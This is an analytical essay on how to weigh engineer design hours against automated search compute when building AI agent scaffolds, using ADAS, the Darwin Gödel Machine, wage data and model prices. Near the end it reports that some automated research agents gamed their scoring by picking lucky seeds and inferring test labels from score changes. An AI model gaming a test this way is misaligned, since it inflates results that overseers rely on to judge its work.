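# Comparing engineer hours with automated search compute in agent design

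## Why engineer hours and search compute have to be compared

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model alone takes in text, returns text and stops. The scaffold writes the model's prompts, connects it to tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is over. Many papers call this software the "harness" or "workflow". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and context that the model works from) from the harness (the loop that runs it), while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing. The broad sense, in which the scaffold is everything in the agent except the model, suits a discussion of design cost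 best. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the matching slogan, "agent = model + harness", to early 2026.

A better scaffold can raise an agent's score without any change to the model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares scaffolds on ProgramBench, a software engineering benchmark. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 with the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and 52.33 with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold. The same swap raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.14 to 52.76. Designing a better scaffold can therefore add roughly eight or nine points, at least on this benchmark.

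Until recently, engineers designed agent scaffolds by hand. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners usually look through failures, adjust their rules of thumb, and iterate on a small number of designs. This takes design hours, the working time that people spend designing and tuning. In an automated search, a program instead proposes, runs and scores many candidate scaffolds, and the cost is mostly for model usage.

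### How the search works

The standard version of the loop comes from Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, usually shortened to ADAS. Most earlier methods searched over prompts and left the rest of the scaffold alone. ADAS lets a language model, the meta-agent, write the scaffold as Python code, so in principle the search can reach any design that a programmer could write. The algorithm runs like this:

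1. An archive starts out with hand-made designs. One is chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers; another is self-refine, where the model criticises and revises its own answer.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new scaffold and writes the code. It then reviews its own proposal twice, looking for lack of novelty and for mistakes.
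3. The system runs the candidate on validation questions, which exist only to score candidates. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error and attempts a repair, up to five times.
4. The candidate goes into the archive along with its score.
5. The loop starts again from step 2 with the larger archive, until it reaches a preset number of iterations.

For multilingual grade-school maths, Hu and colleagues ran 30 iterations and scored each candidate on 128 questions. That makes 3,840 evaluation calls, each of which runs a candidate scaffold on one task to score it. For ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, they ran 25 iterations with 20 questions and five passes over each, which makes 2,500 calls. Neither figure includes repairs or the scoring of the starting designs. A single evaluation call can also involve many model queries. Going by the published code, the best scaffold found for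 ARC makes about forty queries per puzzle if all five of its first attempts survive, while plain chain-of-thought makes one. Each search run still cost only a few hundred dollars, partly because a cheap model (GPT-3.5) ran the candidates and the stronger GPT-4o only wrote them.

Later systems have kept the loop and changed its parts. *SoL-Pi* (2026) lists several derived or related systems: AFlow searches over workflow structures, AgentSquare recombines modular components, and the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies and tests agent code. In Meta-Harness, the meta-agent is a full coding agent that can read the source code, scores and execution logs of every earlier candidate. A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations.

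The search cost is everything spent to find the scaffold: evaluation calls, the meta-agent's tokens, and failed and repeated runs. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) writes an optimiser's budget as the cost of analysing failures plus the cost of evaluating candidate fixes, summed over iterations. The totals can get large when each task is slow. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports ADAS searches for four agents that act in simulated environments. Each search used between 2,100 and 4,536 simulator episodes and roughly 0.5 to 1.0 million tokens of meta-agent output. The episodes took 6.6 to 23.4 hours, and the meta-agent's side of the process added 3.9 to 7.4 hours. Most papers don't report measured figures like these, but even these don't show how many engineer hours a machine hour should count as.

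### What a win leaves out

In the ADAS results, search appears clearly ahead of hand design on maths and reading comprehension. The best scaffold found by search got 53.4% right on the maths test, against 39.0% for the best hand-made one. On reading comprehension the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The gaps on science and general knowledge were about three or four points, and the error ranges overlap.

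The search wrote 30 candidates for each subject and scored every one on questions of the same kind as the final test. The hand-made scaffolds were general techniques from the literature, which Hu and colleagues reimplemented with fixed settings, such as five sampled answers to vote over or two rounds of debate. The paper reports no design hours for them, and no engineer used the same 128 validation questions to tune the debate prompts for multilingual maths. A week of that tuning might have closed the whole gap in scores, half of it, or hardly any. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so it shows only that the searched scaffold is better than an untuned hand-made one.

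The imbalance also runs the other way. Researchers put a good deal of work into inventing chain-of-thought, debate and the other methods in the search's starting archive, and the search did not have to repeat that work. Hu and colleagues also ran the search without these methods. One could reasonably argue that ADAS understates the human contribution to its best agents.

Some recent studies suggest that extra effort can sometimes account for a win. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with plain repeated sampling at comparable budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Without test cases to learn from, the searched scaffolds averaged 67.4% across three models. The starting scaffold got 68.2%, and sampling several answers with that same scaffold and letting the model pick one got 72.3%.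 Search did better than repeated sampling on long games, so the result doesn't apply to search in general. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) also found little difference at equal budget on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The searched scaffold scored 0.657 and the stock one 0.642, and their results differed on only four tasks. Both studies compare search with other uses of compute rather than with an engineer's work, but they show that a scaffold search's apparent advantage can disappear when the alternative gets a similar budget.

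More effort doesn't always produce better results, though. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), the largest search budget was 24 times the smallest, yet the method with the smallest budget had the best or joint-best pass rate in eight of twelve settings. That method is the paper's own, which calls for a little caution, but larger budgets didn't consistently go with higher pass rates among the older methods either. A bigger budget on one side is therefore a reason to doubt a comparison, but it doesn't prove that the budget caused the difference in results.

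Automated search methods are fairly easy to compare on equal terms. Lee and colleagues gave each one the same number of scaffold evaluations on their text classification task. But the hand-made scaffolds in their comparison were already finished, so a cap on evaluations has no obvious meaning for them. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that its searched scaffolds cost $0.232 per task on average, against $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-engineered ones. This is deployment cost, the cost of running a finished scaffold on each task. It is useful for choosing a scaffold, but it doesn't show how much engineering time or search compute went into developing it.

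### The exchange rate

To put the two kinds of effort on one scale, we need an exchange rate: the number of design hours that count as equal to a given amount of search cost. Write H for design hours, S for search cost in some fixed unit, and r for the exchange rate in hours per unit. The total effort behind a scaffold is then

effort = H + r × S

Both terms can appear on both sides. Engineers run evaluations while they tune, and a search needs someone to set it up.

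The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of search compute is 1,000 evaluation calls plus the meta-agent tokens that go with them. One team builds a scaffold by hand in 30 hours, with a negligible number of test runs. A second team spends 6 hours setting up a search, which uses 12 units. Both scaffolds solve 70% of the same held-out tasks, which neither team used during search or tuning.

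| Exchange rate (hours per unit) | Effort behind the searched scaffold | Effort behind the hand-made scaffold | Cheaper to design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 12 = 18 hours | 30 hours | searched |
| 2 | 6 + 24 = 30 hours | 30 hours | tie |
| 3 | 6 + 36 = 42 hours | 30 hours | hand-made |

Neither scaffold changes from row to row. The winner changes at a rate of 2, the hours saved (24) divided by the units used (12), so anyone who declares a winner is assuming a rate above or below 2, even if they don't state it.

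Unequal scores make the comparison harder. Suppose the searched scaffold solves 74%. At a rate of 1, it still wins because it took less effort and scored higher. At a rate of 3, it took 12 more hours than the hand-made scaffold, so the comparison depends on whether the engineers would have gained those four points in 12 more hours. Answering that would require an hour-by-hour record of how the hand-made scaffold improved.

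The exchange rate between engineer hours and search compute doesn't matter if one scaffold took less of both and scores at least as well, because that scaffold is better at any positive rate. But search is meant to use compute in place of people's hours, so the automatically designed scaffold typically takes fewer hours and the hand-designed one takes less compute.

The rate can also change with the search algorithm, so measuring it once is not enough. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) reran an ADAS-style loop and varied how much of the archive the meta-agent sees. The average test score over four datasets was 52.2 when the meta-agent saw every earlier design, as in the original algorithm, and 55.9 when it saw only the seven starting designs. These are averages of three runs with a fair amount of spread, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still,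 if a small change to the loop can alter what a round of searching achieves, a rate calculated from one search algorithm's results may be badly off for the next.

### Two questions to settle

Anyone comparing engineer time with search compute must first choose a method, and the literature and common practice offer three. The first converts both into money, using the search's compute bill and the engineers' loaded wage (hourly pay plus benefits and overhead). The second sets the conversion rate by how many hours a person would need to reach the same result as the search. The third avoids conversion by giving every approach the same budget of one stated resource and comparing what each achieves with it.

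The other question is whether building a scaffold once and reusing it should count differently from human tuning that starts afresh for each task. El and colleagues split the cost of a searched agent into a fixed design cost and a cost per example, so they can ask how many examples it takes to recover the design cost. The best scaffold that ADAS found on multilingual maths was reused on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems, without a new search. It scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made scaffold.

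The answer can reverse the results in the table above. At a rate of 3, the search took 42 hours and the engineers took 30. If the searched scaffold then handles a second task unchanged, while the engineers need another 30 hours, the search total stays at 42 and the engineers' total rises to 60. This reversal depends heavily on that assumption, however, because hand-made designs get reused too. Hu and colleagues, for example, applied chain-of-thought prompting, which is a hand-made design, to every subject they tested.

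## Converting both sides into money

Whoever pays for a scaffold can usually buy it in either form. A team with $22,000 can spend it on model calls or on an engineer's time, and money that goes to one can't go to the other. The price of a search therefore measures what the team gives up by running it, which is what a funder choosing between the two wants to know. To express a search bill in design hours, divide it by the loaded wage:

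equivalent hours = search cost in dollars / loaded wage

At a loaded wage of $150 an hour, a $300 search costs as much as two hours of design. The two teams in the invented example above tied at two hours per unit of compute, so at this wage the searched scaffold is cheaper to design as long as a unit costs less than $300. The exchange rate between hours and compute can't be observed directly, but it can be calculated from the hourly wage and the price of compute, both of which anyone can look up.

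Converting to dollars also makes it possible to add resources that have no other common unit. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. SATLUTION improves solvers rather than agent scaffolds, but its costs have a similar makeup. The agents' tokens cost $1,938, and testing the solvers took an estimated 90,000 CPU hours, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at Amazon's cloud prices. Counting only tokens would leave out more than four fifths of the total.

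### The Darwin Gödel Machine's bill

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue on financial grounds for a search over coding agents. The search starts from a simple agent with two tools, a shell and a file editor. In each of 80 iterations, a language model reads the test logs of an agent from the archive and suggests an improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best agent scored 50.0%.

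The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. To save money, the search tests each new agent on ten tasks first, then on fifty more if the agent can still edit code. Only the strongest agents get the largest test, which has 200 tasks. Testing an agent on sixty tasks cost about $350, or just under $6 per task. Eighty such tests would cost $28,000, more than the whole run, so a fair number of agents presumably failed early.

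Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablation baselines, versions of the search with one component removed. In one, the agent that makes the modifications never improves. The other keeps no archive and always modifies the latest working agent. Each cost about $10,000.

Zhang and colleagues note in their cost appendix that many leading SWE-bench agents come from companies with full-time researchers and engineers, whose labour is expensive. They suggest that their search is potentially more efficient once one compares the price of this talent with the price of API usage, but they don't do the calculation. Neither the main text nor the cost appendix gives a number of engineer hours for any hand-made agent. The closest they come is a remark that people had developed and tested Aider, an open-source coding agent, over a year, which could mean one person's evenings or a team's full-time work.

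So only the search side of the comparison can be calculated. The dollar amounts below are Zhang and colleagues' estimates, and the wages are assumptions.

| Assumed loaded wage | One run ($22,000) | One run and both baselines ($42,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $75 an hour | 293 hours | 560 hours |
| $150 an hour | 147 hours | 280 hours |
| $300 an hour | 73 hours | 140 hours |

The answers range from just under two to fourteen forty-hour weeks. Part of that spread comes from the choice of column. A company that only wants the agent could skip the baselines, but researchers need them to show that self-modification and the archive help.

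Whether the suggestion about talent is plausible depends almost entirely on how many hours engineers spent on the rival agent, which the paper doesn't report. If three engineers spent a year on it, their wages would far exceed the search's $22,000 at any rate in the table. If one engineer spent three weeks on it, the bill at $150 an hour would be $18,000, which is less than the search cost.

A cost comparison is also fair only if the agents perform similarly well. The best agent from the search was comparable to the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but Zhang and colleagues say that it fell short of the best closed-source agents. Those are often built by the kind of expensive teams that the cost argument is about, so some of the extra money may well have bought better performance.

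The conversion is more useful when the search bill is much smaller, like the few hundred dollars of an ADAS search. Even $500 buys less than seven hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour and less than two at $300, so the choice of wage hardly matters if the hand-made alternative took a week.

Money comparisons also work better when someone has measured how long people take. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for roughly 3% of the human cost. That edge is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which the organisation METR measures in skilled people's working time, so the human side of the comparison starts from hours. However, the estimate is for doing tasks, so the 3% can't be carried over to designing scaffolds.

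### Which wage to use

Software developers in the United States earned an average of $71.20 an hour in May 2025, with a median of $65.38, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). These figures leave out benefits, overtime and some bonuses, so they understate what employers pay. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that wages made up 68.5% of what private employers paid for full-time workers in June 2026, and benefits made up the rest. Dividing $71.20 by 0.685 gives a rough estimate of $104 an hour for the full cost of a developer.

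At $104 an hour, one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs as much as about 212 engineer hours, and all three runs as much as about 404. These figures are still approximate, because the 68.5% is an average over all private-sector jobs, not just developers, and doesn't cover offices, equipment or management.

The same wage gives a rough check on SATLUTION. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* compares SATLUTION's total cost, less than $20,000, with "several person-months" of expert work. A month of 173 hours at $104 costs about $18,000. If "several" means three or more, SATLUTION was cheaper than the expert work, but the paper asserts the person-months without measuring them.

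Pay also varies widely around the average. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the lowest-paid tenth of developers earn less than $82,460 a year and the highest-paid tenth earn more than $214,670. With the same correction and a 2,080-hour year, those thresholds are about $58 and $151 an hour. The $22,000 run equals 380 hours at the lower rate and 146 at the higher rate. The $150 rate in the table therefore fits someone near the top of the national range, while $75 is too low for an average American developer once benefits are included. A rate of $300 might suit a scarce specialist or an outside consultant.

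The conversion also depends on location. Data USA's *Software developers* gives average pay in 2024 as $210,937 in Washington state and $154,076 nationally. The same search would convert to 27% fewer engineer hours at Washington pay than at the national average.

Raising the assumed wage from $75 to $300 cuts the search's cost in engineer hours to a quarter, but an engineer who earns $300 an hour presumably gets more design work done in that hour. Where a study has recorded hours, it makes more sense to multiply them by the pay of the people who worked them and compare the two sides in dollars. Converting dollars into hours is mostly useful for giving a sense of scale, and the result means little unless the wage appears beside it.

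The argument for money also assumes that the team can exchange engineer hours for compute, and compute for engineer hours. A university group with free API credits and no salary budget can't turn the credits into an engineer. A company that is short of engineers may not be able to hire one for 147 hours next month at any normal wage. Market prices are a poor guide to what either gives up, but they work better for an organisation with a flexible budget and time to plan.

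### List prices and the cost of computing

Search bills can be inaccurate too, because most published ones multiply tokens by a provider's list price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collects 21,024 posted prices for language models and warns that discounts for cached prompts, batch processing and long-term commitments can push the real price below the list price. The public record mostly doesn't show these discounts. Subsidies and strategic pricing can also put posted prices far from the provider's costs. One model in Zhu's data had three different prices at its release, depending on the seller.

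Models with a listed price of zero are an extreme case. Under the formula, a search on one of them would be worth no engineer hours, however many chips it used. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) drops such models from its data on the assumption that they were promotional offers.

The choice of model affects the cost even more than discounts do. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that, at October 2026 list prices, the same simple data agent cost $8.46 per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, an open-weight model. A thousand evaluation calls would therefore cost $8,460 or $55, equivalent to 56 hours or 22 minutes of engineer time at $150 an hour. The models aren't equally capable, but converting a number of calls into money requires knowing which model made them.

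Even with the model fixed, the bill from one run is a noisy estimate of what a search costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use varies widely between problems and between runs, so a second run of the Darwin Gödel Machine might have cost noticeably more or less than $22,000.

### What falling prices do to the rate

Wages change slowly. Private-sector wages and salaries in the United States rose 3.1% in the year to June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent* (2026). Model prices can change much faster, so they cause most of the movement in the exchange rate between engineer hours and compute.

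Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time. They estimated that, for models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. A fivefold fall would cut the Darwin Gödel Machine's bill from $22,000 to $4,400 in a year. At $150 an hour, the engineer time that the bill could buy would drop from 147 hours to 29, without any change in the search or in what engineers can do.

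The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench, the benchmark that matters most here. The central estimate is that prices fall 4.7-fold a year, but it comes from 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also gives a fall of five to ten times a year for a fixed capability, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the capability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, so part of the fall may come from how researchers measure capability.

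These estimates apply to a team that repeats the search with a model of the same ability. Many teams would use the best model available instead, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year. In their example, inference gets ten times cheaper but a one-point gain takes a hundred times more inference, so the cost rises tenfold.

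*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) allows a rough check because it compares its own search method with the Darwin Gödel Machine on newer models. A full SWE-bench run of either method cost about $13,000, equivalent to 87 engineer hours at $150 an hour. The two papers may not have used the same settings, so the drop from $22,000 isn't a clean measure of the change in prices. A better comparison is the cost of sixty SWE-bench tasks, which was $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original work, $370 with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the two newer models, only Haiku 4.5 made evaluation cheaper.

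Price per token and price per completed task can also move differently, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Zhu estimates that, for a given level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, rather than from price cuts on existing models. The capability-adjusted price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

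Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task. They aren't good evidence that prices stayed flat either, because the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the overall price of AI falls 13-fold a year. Zhu cites a per-task estimate of the same size by Emberson and Roodman, but says the per-task series can't test it because it covers only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

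Most of a search's cost is evaluation calls, so the per-task price is the one that matters, and it is also the price on which estimates differ most. The table applies each estimate to the $22,000 run for one year, with the wage held at $150. The results illustrate how far the estimates diverge and are not forecasts.

| Assumption about the following year | Search bill | Equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
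| No change in price per task | $22,000 | 147 |
| 40% fall per token (Zhu), same tokens per task | $13,200 | 88 |
| Fivefold fall (Gundlach and colleagues) | $4,400 | 29 |
| Tenfold fall (Gundlach and colleagues) | $2,200 | 15 |
| Thirteenfold fall (Epoch AI) | $1,692 | 11 |

### Publishing the raw quantities

A defender of the money method can reply that researchers can publish tokens, calls and hours, and readers can apply the prices for their own place and year. Gundlach and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to publish data on price and resource use.

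The dollar figures that papers publish now can be hard to compare. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, tries to compare the costs of several systems and finds that the published figures measure different things. One is the total for a whole campaign, another is the cost per solved problem, and a third is the cost per problem attempted. For a system that solves half its problems, the cost per solved problem is twice the cost per problem attempted.

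A paper that reports only a total, such as "50 million tokens", leaves out most of what a reader needs to calculate the cost, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's token use and cost at one model's list prices. On the low-effort setting, cached input (text that the provider has already processed and can reuse) made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and more than half of the cost.

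Some papers do report the split. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists the AI work used to produce the paper, with the equivalent API charge and, where the software recorded them, token counts by class. Some rows have no price because no published rate was available or the log didn't separate the classes, and the paper warns readers not to treat these gaps as zero cost. When a model has no matching price, *WorkFactory* (2026) uses a stand-in, such as a common price for models of similar size.

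Changing token prices can also change which search is cheaper. Suppose one search uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, and another uses 40 million and 20 million. With input at $1 per million and output at $5, the first costs $150 and the second $140. If output costs $10 per million instead, the first costs $200 and the second $240. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves a general version of this result for pairs of tasks. Readers can see such reversals if they have the raw data, but they still have to choose the prices.

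Repricing the bill also doesn't give the cost of repeating the search, because providers withdraw old models, and a replacement would use a different number of tokens and propose different scaffolds. Repricing the human side is harder still, since it requires a record of the hours worked, and Zhang and colleagues' paper has none. Even with perfect records, a funder would learn only how much engineering time $22,000 could have bought, not whether an engineer could have taken the same starting agent from 20% to 50% in 147 hours.

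## Setting the rate by the hours a person needs for the same result

The equal-result method sets the exchange rate as the number of hours a person needs to achieve what one unit of search achieves. For example, if a search raises an agent's score from 20% to 50%, an engineer could start with the same 20% agent and log the hours it takes to reach 50%. If this took 300 hours, the search did 300 hours' worth of design work, whatever the engineer earns.

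A funder can then compare the hours a person needs with the hours the search money would buy. At $150 an hour, the $22,000 spent on the search would pay for 147 hours of an engineer's time. The search was cheaper if a person needs 300 hours to reach 50%, but the engineer would have been cheaper if a person needs 80. The hours are much harder to find out than the wage, though, because somebody has to do the work by hand.

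### Reading the rate off two curves

The measurement uses two curves, one plotting the best score so far against design hours and the other plotting it against search compute. For any score that both curves reach, they show how many hours and how much compute it took. The engineers and the search should start from the same scaffold, use the same model and develop on the same tasks, and their final scores should come from held-out tasks. Otherwise one side may look faster only because it had a better start or an easier test.

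Setting up a search takes hours too, so these come off the human side:

average rate = (design hours by hand − set-up hours for the search) / search units

The two invented teams in the opening example give one point, at 70%, where the average rate is (30 − 6) / 12 = 2 hours per unit. The table adds more invented points on the same two curves.

| Score | Hours by hand | Search units, after 6 set-up hours | Average rate | Rate for the latest step |
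|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | |
| 60% | 15 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 30 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 74% | 60 | 18 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 78% | not reached in 80 | 30 | none | none |

The last column shows the marginal rate, which is the extra engineer hours since the row above divided by the extra units of search. Going from 70% to 74% takes 30 more engineer hours or 6 more units of search, so each of those units replaces 5 hours, compared with an average of 3 over the whole project. Both rates rise down the table because I chose curves in which the engineers' gains level off sooner than the search's.

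If the search's score leveled off before the person's, both rates would fall instead. So a statement like "one unit of search is worth two hours" is true only at a particular score.

The difference between average and marginal rates can change what a team should do. Suppose one unit of search costs as much as 3 hours of design at current wages and prices. Getting to 70% from scratch is cheaper by hand, as in the opening example. Going from 70% to 74% takes another 30 hours by hand, while a search would cost the equivalent of 6 + 18 = 24 hours, including set-up. The cheapest plan is therefore to design by hand first and search afterwards, but only if the search can improve the engineers' scaffold as readily as one of its own.

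The rate at 78% can't be calculated, because the engineers gave up after 80 hours without reaching that level. If they would have reached it eventually, the rate must be above (80 − 6) / 30, or about 2.5 hours per unit. That lower bound is less than the rate at 74%, so it adds very little. If they would never have reached it, no number of hours would match the search's result.

### A record of one person's tuning

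*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, contains an unusually detailed record of a prompt engineer's work. The engineer, an expert and the survey's lead author, wrote prompts for a model to decide whether posts from an online support forum for suicidal people showed "entrapment", the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation. The engineer developed the prompts on 121 labelled posts, and another 100 served as the test set. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses entrapment or labels a post as entrapment when it is not.

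The work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. At first the score was zero because the model's answers weren't in a usable format. The model also kept giving mental health advice instead of labels until the engineer switched to another version of GPT-4. A prompt with a description of entrapment then scored 0.40, and adding ten labelled examples raised this to 0.45. The next four prompts scored lower. The one after that, which had ten examples with reasoning written by the model, scored 0.53. None of the ten later variations described in the survey scored higher.

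The last part of the 20 hours produced no gain. The record is in steps rather than minutes, so it doesn't show how many hours had passed when the score reached 0.53. It's also unclear whether the later hours should count. They weren't needed to reach 0.53, but the engineer couldn't know that in advance, and any project that continues until progress stops will include some hours like these. A search has the same problem with candidates it tests after finding its best one, so the same rule must apply to the engineer and the search.

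Luck also affected the score, so one person's curve is an unreliable basis for an exchange rate. The engineer had accidentally pasted a background email into the prompt twice, and removing the duplicate cut the score from 0.53 to 0.45. Another engineer with the same skills could easily have spent 20 hours without making that mistake. Even with an unchanged prompt, the score could vary by as much as 0.04 between runs, which is most of the gain from the first ten examples.

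For the automated search, the survey used DSPy, a framework that optimises prompts against a chosen score. After 16 iterations on the same development posts, its best prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts. This isn't comparable with the engineer's 0.53, which comes from the development posts, but *The Prompt Report* states that the DSPy prompt did much better than the engineer's prompts on the test posts.

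The test doesn't establish that 16 iterations of DSPy are worth at least 20 hours of an expert's time, because the two sides used different versions of GPT-4. The survey also gives neither the running time nor the cost of the DSPy run, so there is no measure of search effort to set against the expert's hours. The human contribution isn't fully separate either, since one of the two DSPy prompts tested had small manual changes. The survey concludes that automation combined with human revision worked best. It presents the exercise as an illustration of how prompt engineers work, which is probably the right way to read it.

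RE-Bench, also from 2024, has a design that suits the method better. *ARE-bench* (2026) cites it as an evaluation of language model agents against human experts in AI research and development. RE-Bench compares the two at several time budgets, which gives several points on each curve and would show whether the lead changes as the budget grows. Because it compares scores at equal times, getting a rate still requires finding the time each side needs to reach the same score. Its agents are also two years old, and few people would run a search with them now.

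### When people never reach the machine's score

In some newer comparisons, the gap between people and machines is so large that the two curves barely overlap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The agents looked for training methods rather than scaffolds, but used a similar loop of proposing, running and scoring. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

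Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls.

Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked 112 hours. Dividing $18,000 by 112 gives about $161 of search per human hour. The search and the researchers produced very different results, so this figure is not an exchange rate between them.

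A rate based on equal results requires both the human hours and the compute needed to reach the same score. The published results don't include the hours people would need to match the agents' 0.97, or a usable figure for the compute agents would need to match the researchers' 0.23. The agents had the researchers' baseline code from the start, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) plots their progress from the human baseline at hour zero. Getting the compute figure would require running the agents without that code and recording how much compute they had used when they passed 0.23. Alternatively, the researchers could have kept working toward 0.97, although the published results don't show whether they were still improving after seven days.

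The 0.97 also needs some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, and some worked out test labels by changing one answer and watching the score. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to new kinds of data, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic describes the coding score as still double the human baseline. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' leading methods gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents' lead, and therefore any rate based on it, depends heavily on which of these tests counts as "the same result".

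A task in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) shows the same difficulty even more clearly. Each new Claude model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

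No one has measured how long a person would need to reach 52x, and estimates vary widely with the assumption used. If every additional multiple takes equally long, going from 1x to 52x takes 17 times the 4 to 8 hours needed to reach 4x, or 68 to 136 hours. If every fourfold improvement takes equally long, 52x needs only 11 to 23 hours. Both estimates could be far too low, since the easy improvements tend to come first and a person might never find the rest. Anthropic itself warns against anchoring on the absolute multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

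A rate set at 4x would be more defensible, because both sides have passed that level. Calculating it would require knowing how much compute Mythos Preview had used when it first reached 4x, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Where nobody has done the work by hand, people sometimes estimate how long it would have taken. Anthropic describes a batch of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. The formula can use an estimate like this in place of measured hours, but the rate is then only as accurate as the engineer's guess. Anthropic also notes that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In that case, four years may be a fair measure of the work done, but the company didn't save four years of anyone's time.

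### Which hours to divide

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes closer to a usable rate because it records when the agents outperformed the human researchers. The agents developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. For seven of these, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, each given up to eight hours, also contributed 30 ideas. A method's score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closes, or zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

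A team of five agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.9. The agents worked in parallel, so the third column below multiplies the clock hours by five. The last column uses eight hours for each human idea, the most the researchers could have spent under the rules.

| Behaviour | Clock hours to pass the best human idea | Agent-hours | Human ideas | Maximum human hours |
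|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14.5 | 72.5 | 7 | 56 |
| Deception | 9.7 | 48.5 | 6 | 48 |
| Sycophancy | 7.4 | 37 | 4 | 32 |
| Social bias | 6.7 | 33.5 | 4 | 32 |
| Power seeking | 3.5 | 17.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 2.8 | 14 | 3 | 24 |
| Reward hacking | 0.0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

On deception, the agents needed 48.5 agent-hours to pass the best of six human ideas. If only the winning researcher's time counts, an agent-hour is worth at most 8 / 48.5, or about 0.16 human hours. If all six researchers' time counts, it is worth up to 48 / 48.5, or about one human hour. The second calculation seems fairer, because the agent-hours include the agents' failed attempts and nobody knew in advance whose idea would win. But one person with 48 hours would probably work differently from six people with eight hours each, so the total can't be treated as the time one person would need for the same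 result.

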